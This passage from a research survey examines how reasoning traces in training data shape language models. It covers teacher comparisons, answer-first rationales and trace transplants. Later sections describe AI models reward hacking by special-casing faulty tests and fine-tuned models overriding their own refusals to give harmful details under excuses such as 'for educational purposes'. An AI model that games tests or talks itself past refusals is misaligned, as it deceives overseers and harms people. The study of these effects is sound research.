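Later work found similar results with wrong answers. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), models trained on 25,778 long traces with wrong answers improved 94.7% as much as models trained on traces with correct answers. A long trace can contain much sound reasoning before it goes wrong, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the trace is bad. The two kinds of traces may also come from different problems, since *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that keeping only traces with correct answers disproportionately removes long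 attempts at hard problems.

The results are different in the rows where the final answer stayed right. When Li, Cao and colleagues changed only the steps and kept the complete written solution that follows them, the model lost all of its improvement. With steps from other problems, it ended 12 points below where it had started. A pretrained model can therefore be very sensitive to its training traces, even when every example ends with a clean solution and the right answer.

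After training on shuffled steps, a model opened more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. A model trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". These models learned to write incoherent reasoning, which probably led them to wrong answers.

These traces jump from one problem to another at every step, and that disorder may cause more of the damage than their irrelevance does. This could explain why traces from other problems did no harm in the maze experiments, where each swapped trace was still a complete, orderly search. Swapping whole traces between problems here would separate the two effects, since each trace would be coherent but irrelevant.

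The digits are a special case. Accuracy barely fell when 70% of them were randomized, but collapsed to 2.7% when all of them were. This may be because, at 70%, the correct digit is still the most common one. It stays in place 30% of the time and is redrawn by chance another 7%, for a total of 37%, while each of the other nine digits appears 7% of the time. A model that picks the most likely digit would therefore still write the correct one. At 100%, the correct digit is no more likely than any other. Li, Cao and colleagues don't say whether they also randomized the final answers. The collapse would be easier to explain if they did.

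### Style without the original reasoning

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, asked whether a model needs a reasoning model's traces or only their style. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and had GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, write imitations. They used a template to instruct GPT-4o to move through four stages and mark changes of direction with phrases such as "Wait" and "What if". They kept only traces with correct answers, about 18,000 from each model, and made the two sets of questions overlap as much as possible.

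In one further version, they deleted the traces. In another, they had a different model alter the imitations to lead to wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Right answers without traces | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
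| Imitations leading to wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| Imitations leading to right answers | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces leading to right answers | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

The imitations brought most of the improvement, though a smaller share in the largest model. They also give unusually good evidence that fine-tuning can bring out a skill the model already has. After training on GPT-4o's imitations, Qwen2.5 32B solved 46.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, while GPT-4o solved 16.7% with the same template. These figures are rough because there were only 30 problems, but Qwen is very unlikely to have learned from GPT-4o how to solve problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve. More likely, the traces got Qwen to reason for longer using abilities it already had.

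The row with wrong answers again doesn't hold the final answer fixed. Lippmann and Yang point out that these traces still contain correct reasoning up to the answer, and they don't claim that style alone improves reasoning. The traces are nearly the reverse of wrong traces with right answers, and models trained on this mostly sound reasoning with wrong answers did better than models trained on right answers with no reasoning.

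Misra and colleagues found that right traces with wrong answers did the most damage. Their result probably differs from Lippmann and Yang's because the final answers in their data contradict the traces, so the model learns to disregard its own reasoning. Lippmann and Yang's altered traces lead to the wrong answers they end with, so a model can still learn that the answer follows from the reasoning.

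### Correct traces from different teachers

The effect of a trace is easier to isolate when all traces are competent and all answers are right. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9 points on programming and 2.6 on mathematics, even though QwQ-32B itself usually scores lower. So the strongest model doesn't necessarily write the best training traces. *Learning to Reason* (Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's gpt-oss as teachers of mathematics.

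*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* compares DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b as teachers. Both solved the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only traces that reached the right answer. They then trained four models on each teacher's traces. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | DeepSeek traces | gpt-oss traces |
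|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Training on one set of sound traces rather than another, with the same questions and final answers, changed accuracy by about 5 points in three models and by 21 points in the fourth. The difference persisted when the researchers trained the models for longer and when they raised the output limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens.

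Models learned less from the DeepSeek traces even though they could predict them more easily. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss ones. Most of this gap comes from routine text. After training, about three-quarters of the tokens in the DeepSeek traces had a loss below 0.1, which pulls the average down. The losses were proportionally much closer, at 1.5 and 1.8, on words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" or "Thus".

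The researchers think the important difference is how often a trace branches. They had another model label every step, and 33.3% of DeepSeek's steps proposed a new idea, against 22.5% of gpt-oss's. DeepSeek followed one proposal with another 53% of the time, against 34% for gpt-oss. Models trained on DeepSeek's traces also branched often, and some returned to ideas they had already abandoned.

Two interventions support this explanation. In one, the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained the models. Models trained on gpt-oss traces got considerably worse, while those trained on DeepSeek traces hardly changed and sometimes improved, as we would expect if many of DeepSeek's steps did not contribute to its answers.

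In the other, they ranked the DeepSeek traces by how many of their steps contained words such as "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B reached 59.6% when trained on the half with the fewest such steps, 56.2% on the half with the most, and 57.4% on the full set. Removing the longest fifth of the full set lowered accuracy to 54.5%, so the benefit doesn't come simply from shorter traces.

Branching probably explains only part of the difference between the teachers. For Qwen3-8B, filtering recovered 2.2 of the 5.3 points that separated them. Filtering removes problems along with their traces, so the filtered sets no longer contain the same questions. The teachers also differ in other ways. For example, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1's traces as generally more detailed. The matched comparison shows that the choice of traces matters, but it doesn't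 establish which property is responsible.

### The same solutions with and without long traces

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on mathematical reasoning helps in other subjects. Their first dataset had 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a long trace, a step-by-step solution and a correct answer written by Qwen3-32B. The second left out the long traces but was otherwise identical. The third had human-written solutions to the same problems, and the fourth had long traces for Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The results below are for Qwen3-14B, in percent.

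| Training data | Mathematics (AIME24) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long traces and solutions | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long traces for Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

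Only the comparison between the rows "Long traces and solutions" and "Solutions only" keeps both the questions and the solutions the same. The long traces added 49 points in mathematics and about 15 in each of programming and science, neither of which was in the training data. They slightly reduced the ability to follow instructions. The solutions already contain steps, so this comparison measures what a long exploratory trace adds to a short explanation, rather than what reasoning adds to a bare answer.

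Training on the Countdown traces also led to better results in mathematics, programming and science than training on the solutions-only data, although the game requires only basic arithmetic. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that habits such as backtracking and checking transfer between subjects. The comparison can't prove this because the two datasets differ in their questions as well as their traces. The effect also depended on the model, and InternLM2.5-20B did worse on AIME24 after training on Countdown than after training on solutions only.

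Training length could reverse the conclusion of such an experiment. After one pass through the long traces, Qwen3-14B improved a lot in mathematics but little in other subjects, and it got worse on some tests. With more training, many of these scores recovered and rose above their starting points. Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. For the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples led to 61.7% on AIME24, compared with 48.0% for one pass through 20,000.

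The model's strength also mattered. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same long traces. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test and kept writing overlong responses. Results from Bhambri and colleagues' small models and from OLMo-2-1B therefore may not generalize to stronger models, though those experiments used much shorter traces. A weak model may imitate the style of good reasoning without being able to reason well, in which case its accuracy is poor evidence of the traces' quality.

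The effect of data quality was clearest with the human-written solutions, which were short and sometimes skipped steps. Fine-tuning on them made Qwen3-14B worse on all four tests in the table. Replacing Qwen3-32B with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, on the same questions, made only a modest difference, so changing the teacher doesn't always matter as much as it did between DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b.

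Training on the long traces also changed behaviour unrelated to mathematics. Ren and colleagues gave three models harmful requests before and after training. The models complied much more often after training on the long traces, but the increase was much smaller after training on the same solutions without the traces. Before training, the models often refused briefly. After training on the long traces, they tended to open with a warning, justify answering with a phrase such as "for educational purposes", and then provide the harmful details.

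An automatic search found self-justification of this kind in 67.3% of responses after training on long traces, 31.0% after training on solutions only, and 6.3% before training. At successive points in the training on long traces, this share rose and fell almost exactly with the compliance rate. Ren and colleagues suggest that the traces teach a model to keep trying until it gets past an obstacle, and that it then treats its own refusal as another obstacle. The matched data supports the claim that the traces made the models less safe. It doesn't show that the written excuses caused the compliance, because a model already likely to comply might write an excuse anyway.

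## Whether the effect requires reasoning at test time

Ren and colleagues' results don't show whether their models complied with harmful requests because of the reasoning they wrote or would have complied without it. The same question applies to gains in accuracy. Researchers have tried both removing the written reasoning and replacing it. If the effect depends on that reasoning, removing it should make the effect disappear, and replacing it should change the answer.

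### Answers that come before the rationale

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They gave a larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, multiple-choice questions on common sense or elementary science, along with the correct answers, and had it write a short rationale for each. One question was whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, and the rationale was that bodybuilders tend to be stronger. They then fine-tuned three small models on the same questions and answers, with the rationale before the answer, after it, or left out.

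If a model writes its rationale after the label, the rationale cannot influence the label at test time, so training on such rationales can affect the answer only through the weights. The comparison with a control trained without rationales is also unusually clean, because both models learn to predict the label from the question alone.

| Training output | GPT-2, CommonsenseQA | Phi-1.5, CommonsenseQA | Gemma-2B, CommonsenseQA | GPT-2, QuaRel | Phi-1.5, QuaRel | Gemma-2B, QuaRel |
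|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.11 | 67.77 | 68.53 | 59.05 | 76.82 | 73.39 |
| Rationale, then label | 67.20 | 70.83 | 70.61 | 66.27 | 79.99 | 74.90 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.92 | 72.56 | 72.64 | 71.04 | 81.36 | 78.16 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 34.56 | 19.37 | 25.80 | 32.88 | 45.28 | 20.52 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 69.56 | 72.19 | 71.13 | 70.56 | 81.01 | 76.50 |
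| Label, then 15 key words | 71.30 | 74.82 | 73.85 | 71.26 | 82.69 | 79.03 |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 63.81 | 67.94 | 69.10 | 59.90 | 75.49 | 72.12 |

(The figures are percentages of correct answers.)

All three models did best when trained with the rationale after the label, on these two datasets and on a third, OpenBookQA. They scored between 4 and 16 points higher than when trained on labels alone. So on these questions, the models benefited from training on reasoning without having to write any at test time.

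Shuffling the words of each rationale cut GPT-2's score on CommonsenseQA from 67.20% to 34.56% when the rationale came before the answer, but only from 70.92% to 69.56% when it came after. A model trained with shuffled rationales before the answer has to generate its own shuffled rationale and then answer from it. Much of the drop may come from failing to answer at all. QuaRel questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50%, but all three models scored below that in this setup.

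Masking the rationales supports this reading. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced random words in them with a blank marker. When the rationale came before the label, models trained on heavily masked rationales often wrote blanks until they reached the output limit, and with 60% of the words masked, they did worse than models trained on labels alone. When the rationale came after the label, models kept some of the accuracy gain until more than 60% of the words were masked, then fell back to the level of the label-only models.

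The researchers also looked for the words that produced the gain. They scored each token by its influence on the label in a model that wrote its rationale first, and kept the top 15 out of an average of 36. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Training on these key words after the label worked about as well as training on full rationales, even when the key words were in random order. Words that people picked as important helped less, and words similar in meaning to the label didn't help. The useful words seem to connect the question to the answer. Predicting them probably trains the network to represent the relevant features of the question, much as predicting sentences about texture did for Lampinen and colleagues' agents.

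Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. In a separate test, GPT-2 produced a fixed number of meaningless tokens before the label. Accuracy improved up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and declined, and it never matched the accuracy with real rationales. When the rationale comes after the label, any extra computation comes too late to improve the label.

However, written reasoning had little chance to help in this experiment. The rationales were only a sentence or two long, and the questions required little step-by-step reasoning. Some rationales began with the answer, so a model that wrote the rationale first still gave its answer within a few words.

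### Rationales from other examples, and larger models

Swapping rationales between questions is a stricter control than shuffling their words. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) included this control in a study of a language model with two outputs. One is a classifier that picks a label from the network's state at the end of the question. The other is the usual text output, which is trained to reproduce a rationale from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The classifier never receives the rationale as input, even in training, and only the classifier is used at test time, so the model writes no reasoning before it answers.

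The researchers tested the models on seven language-understanding tasks. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 87.5% when trained with matching rationales, 86.0% when the text output learned only the label, and 82.5% with rationales from other examples. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 81.6%, 78.4% and 65.1%, respectively. The content of the rationales therefore affected the answers through the weights alone, and mismatched rationales were worse than none, as in iGSM. How much worse is less certain, because the researchers trained each version only once, and two of the seven tasks account for more than three-quarters of the smaller model's drop from matching to mismatched rationales.

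*Post-Reasoning* extends the answer-first design, with the answer masked from the loss, to ten open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models trained on about 3,500 math problems, mostly with justifications they had written themselves.

Prompting a model to give an answer followed by a justification can raise accuracy even without training, because the instruction comes before the answer. On problems from AMC 8, a school mathematics competition, this prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 19.8% to 28.7%, and training added nothing. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 17.2% with the prompt and then to 24.6% with training. Averaged over the ten models, training added about two percentage points beyond the prompt's effect on AMC 8, one point on a set of graduate-level science questions, and almost nothing on two broader collections. So training has a direct effect in some larger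 models, but it is usually small.

The choice of justification could matter more than these averages suggest. Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, scored 45.2% on the science questions after training on its own justifications and 36.4% after training on a stronger model's. On mathematics, the subject of the training data, the two versions differed by less than a point. This is only one model, but the result suggests that the choice of justifications can affect performance out of distribution while barely changing it in distribution, even when the model doesn't reason before answering.

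Training a model to give its rationale after the answer doesn't always help. In *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a small model that answers questions about videos improved strongly when trained this way and got worse when trained to give the rationale first. But *Post-Reasoning* cites other work on vision tasks in which training with the rationale last did worse than training without reasoning.

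### Turning thinking off

Unlike these models, which learned to answer first, most reasoning models learn to write a trace first, so testing them without one requires some kind of interruption. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They trained one version of each model on about 386,000 queries and passages with traces and relevance labels from DeepSeek-R1, and another on the same data without the traces. They then tested the trace-trained version a second time, with a ready-made trace containing only a statement that it had finished thinking.

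Each model ranks passages by the probability it gives to the word "true". The scores below are out of 100, and a higher score means that relevant passages rank nearer the top. MS MARCO is in distribution, and BRIGHT contains harder searches from other fields.

| Test set and model | Trained without traces | Trained with traces | Trained with traces, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
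| MS MARCO, Qwen2.5-3B | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| MS MARCO, Qwen2.5-7B | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| BRIGHT, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| BRIGHT, Qwen2.5-3B | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| BRIGHT, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

On MS MARCO, training with traces lowered the score by 4 to 5 points, and most of that loss remained with thinking off. The remaining loss can't come from bad reasoning at test time. It may come from how training changed the weights, or from the unfamiliar format, since these models had never been trained to answer after a dummy trace.

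BRIGHT shows that written reasoning can either hurt or help a model at test time. With thinking off, the largest model recovered almost completely, so its reasoning had been hurting its performance. The smallest model lost another 4 points, so its reasoning had been making up for poor direct answers.

Whether reasoning hurts also depends on how performance is measured. A trace usually ends with a conclusion that the passage is relevant or irrelevant, which pushes the probability of "true" close to 1 or 0 and leaves little difference between scores for ranking passages. When scored as a yes-or-no classifier, the 7-billion-parameter model did better with its trace than without it on four of the five MS MARCO test sets.

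Jedidi and colleagues could be sure that the model wrote no reasoning, because they read only the single token right after the dummy trace. Turning thinking off is a less reliable way to prevent reasoning when the model can write freely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models with thinking off still wrote dozens of reasoning steps, sometimes more than a hundred. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) concludes that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode comes from such reasoning, which the model writes even though thinking is off.

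In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting an answer without reasoning: asking the model for a direct answer, and starting the answer for it and cutting the model off after a few words. For the most accurate of their 36 models, chain-of-thought prompting appeared to add 2.7 points over the requested answers and 16.0 over the forced ones. A thinking-off test that only requests a direct answer could therefore make an effect of written reasoning look like an effect of the weights. Ariel and colleagues add that users can no longer switch reasoning off in flagship models, so outsiders can't easily run the test on the strongest systems.

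A negative result can also mislead, because the effect of training may appear only with the right prompt. *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) trained models on synthetic traces together with a control token, which signals reasoning when included in the prompt. With the token, the trained models wrote little visible reasoning but scored higher, by 3.3 points for a Qwen model and 9.9 for a Mistral model. Without it, their scores dropped significantly. A thinking-off test that also removed the token would have missed most of the effect.

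### When rationales help and when they hurt

Commonsense questions and search results may need little written reasoning. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on each of 18 tasks with and without rationales from GPT-3.5. They kept only rationales that led to the right answer. The models trained with rationales also wrote them at test time. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. They tended to help most on tasks where the model trained without them did worst.

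The harm came from the content of the rationales. When Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with a blank sequence of the same length, accuracy returned to about the level of label-only training. They also examined 100 questions that the label-only models got right and the rationale models got wrong. The model had written illogical or off-topic reasoning in 75 cases and had more or less repeated the question in 23. The answer contradicted the reasoning in only two.

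In one question, Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter because someone wakes up late, and the model has to identify that person. The model wrote that Jeffrey stays up because the other person wakes up late, and answered "Hunter". Errors like this suggest that the harm came through the written text, but they don't prove it, because a model whose weights already favoured "Hunter" might have written the same sentence.

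In reinforcement learning, the effect of training with reasoning also differs between tasks. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained on the same tasks with and without reasoning. On tasks where the traces had little influence on the answers and were little use for verifying them, the models' accuracy differed by about 5 percentage points. On tasks where the traces were influential or verifiable, the average gap was 18 points.

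In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), fine-tuning on reasoning produced 37.5% accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 71%, which was still lower than the accuracy from fine-tuning on direct answers. In one run, the model stopped writing reasoning partway through training.

At the other extreme, hard mathematics apparently requires written reasoning at test time, though a model can do without most of it on easy problems. *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) added examples without reasoning to the training data of Qwen3-8B, which made its outputs much shorter. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3% on the easier problems of GSM8K, but from 76.6% to 43.3% on the competition problems of AIME24. The new examples also changed the model's weights, so the shorter reasoning may not account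 for the whole drop.

Training on traces can also make a model rely more on what it writes. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical exam questions with traces from a DeepSeek model. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.1% with a majority vote over 64 answers. The researchers then forced each model to answer at successive points in its traces. Before the first step, the original model assigned a probability of 0.75 to the answer it would eventually give, compared with 0.64 for the trained model. The trained model also settled on its answer slightly later. We would expect the opposite if training had taught it to decide first and invent reasons afterwards.

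However, the traces the model now depended on were less accurate. Another model, acting as judge, found factual errors in 30.6% of the reasoning steps before training and 50.3% after. On questions that both versions answered correctly, the figures were 22.1% and 37.5%. This can happen on medical exams because a trace can contain a false claim about one option and still end at the right one. In a long calculation, a false step would more often lead to a wrong answer.

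### Moving a trace to another problem

Forcing a model to answer early shows when it settles on an answer, but the reasoning text might only track a decision made inside the network. Testing whether the text changes the answer requires changing the text. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model moves through a small grid in which it must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid, writes a reasoning trace, and chooses left, right, up or down.

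The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the opening of a reasoning trace from another decision, in which the model had chosen a different move. They cut the trace at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length and forced the model to choose. Across 396 mismatched pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.598 to 0.673, depending on the cut, to the move from the trace's original decision, and only 0.129 to 0.165 to the move from the prompt's original decision.

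The prompt still affected the model's choice. With the latest cut, the model's top choice matched the trace in 68.9% of the mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of control pairs, in which prompt and trace agreed. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases and produced the intended move in 1.0%.

A single sentence could also change the model's choice. Okcu and colleagues appended a claim that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched every time when its confidence in its current choice was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when its confidence was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.

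This is strong evidence that the written text influences the choice, but the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Every decision took place on the same grid layout, so a transplanted trace still described the layout correctly and was wrong mainly about the agent's position. Near the end of a trace, the model has often already named its move, so following the trace may only mean copying that word.

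The result for the earliest cut is more interesting but harder to explain. Over the first tenth of its own undisturbed traces, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35, far less than the transplanted moves received. Even before it reasons, the model also tends to favour moving right, so the mix of moves in the pairs may have affected the figures.

*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a more fine-grained version of the transplant. The researchers give a model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and select traces that follow the hint without mentioning it. They then add more and more sentences from such a trace to the same question without the hint, to see how much of the hint's influence the text already contains.

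Training can affect a model's answers through written reasoning only if it changes the traces the model writes and the answers depend on those traces. These transplants are evidence for only the second condition. Like other experiments on finished models, they don't show what training on one kind of trace taught the model.

Exchanging traces between two differently trained models would show whether training changed the traces or how the model responds to them. In the earlier example of special-cased code, one version of the model wrote traces that focused more on the tests after training, and the other responded differently to plain traces. If the original model wrote its code after traces from the first version, it would special-case 32.5% of the time. After traces from the second, it would stay at its original rate of 10.5%.

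### How far each route is supported

The evidence for a direct effect, one that does not depend on written reasoning at test time, is strongest for classification and short multiple-choice questions in models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Wadhwa and colleagues and Xu and colleagues prevented written reasoning from influencing the answer, and the content of the rationales still mattered. For models of up to 70 billion parameters, the evidence comes mainly from *Post-Reasoning*, and the average effect is one or two points. The direct effect can also be harmful, as it probably was for the search models.

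For mathematics and other problems with many dependent steps, the reasoning a model writes at test time is a better explanation for most of the gain than a direct effect of training on its answers. The gains are larger than any seen in answer-first training, and accuracy on hard problems falls sharply when the traces get shorter. But these comparisons are mostly between reasoning and little or no reasoning. When both groups of models train on sound traces, as with the DeepSeek and gpt-oss teachers, it is less clear whether the effect depends on written reasoning. Models trained on DeepSeek's traces branched more in their own reasoning, which suggests that it does but doesn't rule out a direct effect.

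Accuracy results are also a poor guide to whether changes in honesty or compliance depend on reasoning at test time. A model can't do a long calculation without writing it down, but it can lie or agree to a harmful request without reasoning first. A disposition learned from reasoning traces could therefore persist with thinking turned off, even in a model that would lose its gains in mathematics.

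## Honest answers reached through suspicious reasoning

In the opening example, one copy of a model was trained on reasoning about how to get past faulty tests, always followed by honest code. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained real models on similar data in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, and their main model hacked more after training than before. If the traces caused this, a model can learn a disposition from its reasoning even when every answer in the training data contradicts it. But the experiment's design does not rule out other causes.

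### The experiment

The exercises were short Python tasks like `min_of_three`. Each had one incorrect test case, so a program could pass every test only by special-casing that test. Azarbal and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it special-cased at least one test. Their experiment had four steps.

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini the exercises with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question). It told the model to pass the tests even if that took special-casing, or it would get no reward. Another language model judged the programs and found hacks in 28% of them.
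2. They sampled ten attempts per exercise and picked one at random from those that weren't hacks. If all ten were hacks, they dropped the exercise. After another round of filtering and a manual check, they had 146 examples, according to one of the authors in a comment.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the hack-encouraging prompt. They call this recontextualization, because the model trains on responses as if they had come from a different prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same examples with the prompt left in, which they call standard training.
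4. They tested both copies on held-out exercises of the same kind, with and without the hack-encouraging prompt.

The recontextualized copy hacked significantly more often than the original model. The copy that kept the prompt hacked less often, as we would expect from training a model on its own honest programs.

The researchers then trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Recontextualized training increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both of which hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, though, it led to more hacking than standard training did.

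They also trained on examples that were all hacks. Standard training on these produced only slightly more hacking than recontextualized training on honest code. A commenter objected that this comparison is misleading because standard training keeps the prompt that asks for hacks, so the model may learn to hack only when told to. Recontextualized training on hacks is a fairer comparison, and it produced the most hacking.

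### What the traces contained

Most of the 146 traces look ordinary. According to a language model that Azarbal and colleagues used as a judge, 50% mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. One of the researchers read ten traces at random and judged two clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. If the traces caused the extra hacking, a minority of them probably caused most of it.

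The model also arrives at honest code in different ways across the suspicious traces. In one, about adding up digits, it writes that the expected results are wrong and that it will compute the correct ones anyway. In the `min_of_three` trace, it only postpones the special case. A trace for `max_of_three` contains a plan to cheat on a test that expects 10 although the largest of the three numbers is 30. The model writes that it will "enforce the return of the first argument in specific cases", but its program just returns the largest number.

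The first of these traces pairs a temptation with a refusal, which might make a model more honest. The last pairs a plan to cheat with code that doesn't follow it. A model that learns to write such plans may carry them out on the next exercise, since models usually try to write code that matches their reasoning. The published experiment trained on all the traces together. One commenter suggested separating those that explicitly reject hacking, to see whether the rejection has more effect than the scheming.

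The "perfect labels" in the title also mean only that no program special-cases a test, so a program can still be incorrect. One of the ten random examples has to count the swaps needed to sort a list of 0s and 1s. Its trace gives the correct method, which is to count the 0s to the right of each 1, but its code counts the 0s to the left. For the list 1, 0, the code returns 0 when the answer is 1. This looks like an ordinary bug, which a filter for special-casing isn't designed to remove.

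### How honest examples could increase hacking

The same examples can push a model in opposite directions, depending on how it behaved before training. Suppose that with the hack-encouraging prompt, half of GPT-4o-mini's traces are test-minded, and that it hacks after 50% of those and 6% of the others. Its overall hack rate is then 28%, as in the experiment, though the other numbers are invented. Filtering out the hacks removes more test-minded traces than plain ones, so the test-minded share falls from 50% to 0.25 / 0.72, or about 35%.

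The filter therefore leaves traces that are more innocent than those the model normally writes with that prompt. But without the prompt, the model might write test-minded traces only 5% of the time, so its hack rate would start at 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.06, or 8.2%. Suppose recontextualized training raises the test-minded share to 35% but halves the chance of a hack after either kind of trace, since every example ends honestly. The overall hack rate would still rise to 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.03, or 10.7%, even though the model is more honest after any given trace.

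A model that already writes test-minded traces 60% of the time without the prompt would start with a hacking rate of 32.4%. If the same training brought it to the same shares, it would also end at 10.7%. This difference in starting points would explain why hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in the GPT-4.1 models.

A commenter on the post proposed a similar mechanism, in which the model's reasoning habits are easier to change than its answering habits, and the model tends to make its answers consistent with its reasoning. Another commenter expected that much longer training would eventually bring hacking below its original rate. That would happen in the example if training kept lowering the chance of a hack after a trace focused on the tests.

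If this explanation is right, the extra hacking depends on reasoning written at test time, so most of it should disappear when the recontextualized model has to write its program without a trace. If the hacking remains, training must have changed how the model writes code directly.

### Other explanations

The recontextualized and standard groups trained on the same traces and programs, and only the prompt differed, so this is not strictly a fixed-answer experiment. It shows that removing the prompt matters, but we need further evidence to attribute that effect to the traces.

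The post lacks an obvious control, which is to train on the honest programs alone, without the prompt or the traces. Commenters suggested this, and one guessed that most of the increase would vanish. An author agreed that the control would be very informative. However, a model trained without traces may also stop writing them, which would complicate the comparison. A cleaner control would keep the programs and rewrite the traces so that they no longer discuss passing the tests.

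#### Hidden traits in the data

One alternative is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. In one experiment, recounted in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

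Something similar could happen here if GPT-4o-mini's honest programs carried traces of the prompt it had when it wrote them. Azarbal and colleagues tested this by training the other OpenAI models on the same examples, assuming that subliminal learning doesn't transfer between different base models. Recontextualized training still led to more hacking than standard training, so they conclude that the effect isn't purely subliminal. They say subliminal learning may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where it was largest.

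The conclusion is reasonable, but an author concedes in the comments that some traits may pass between base models after all, which weakens the test. There is also some doubt about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the fine-tuning method that Prasad and colleagues used. It also notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes it hard to apply findings from open models to GPT-4o-mini.

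A model could also learn both from what the traces say and, through subliminal learning, from hidden patterns in them. A footnote to the post mentions a clarification by Alex Cloud that subliminal learning can occur with data whose meaning is related to the trait. Traces about passing tests are related to hacking.

#### Hacks that survived the filter

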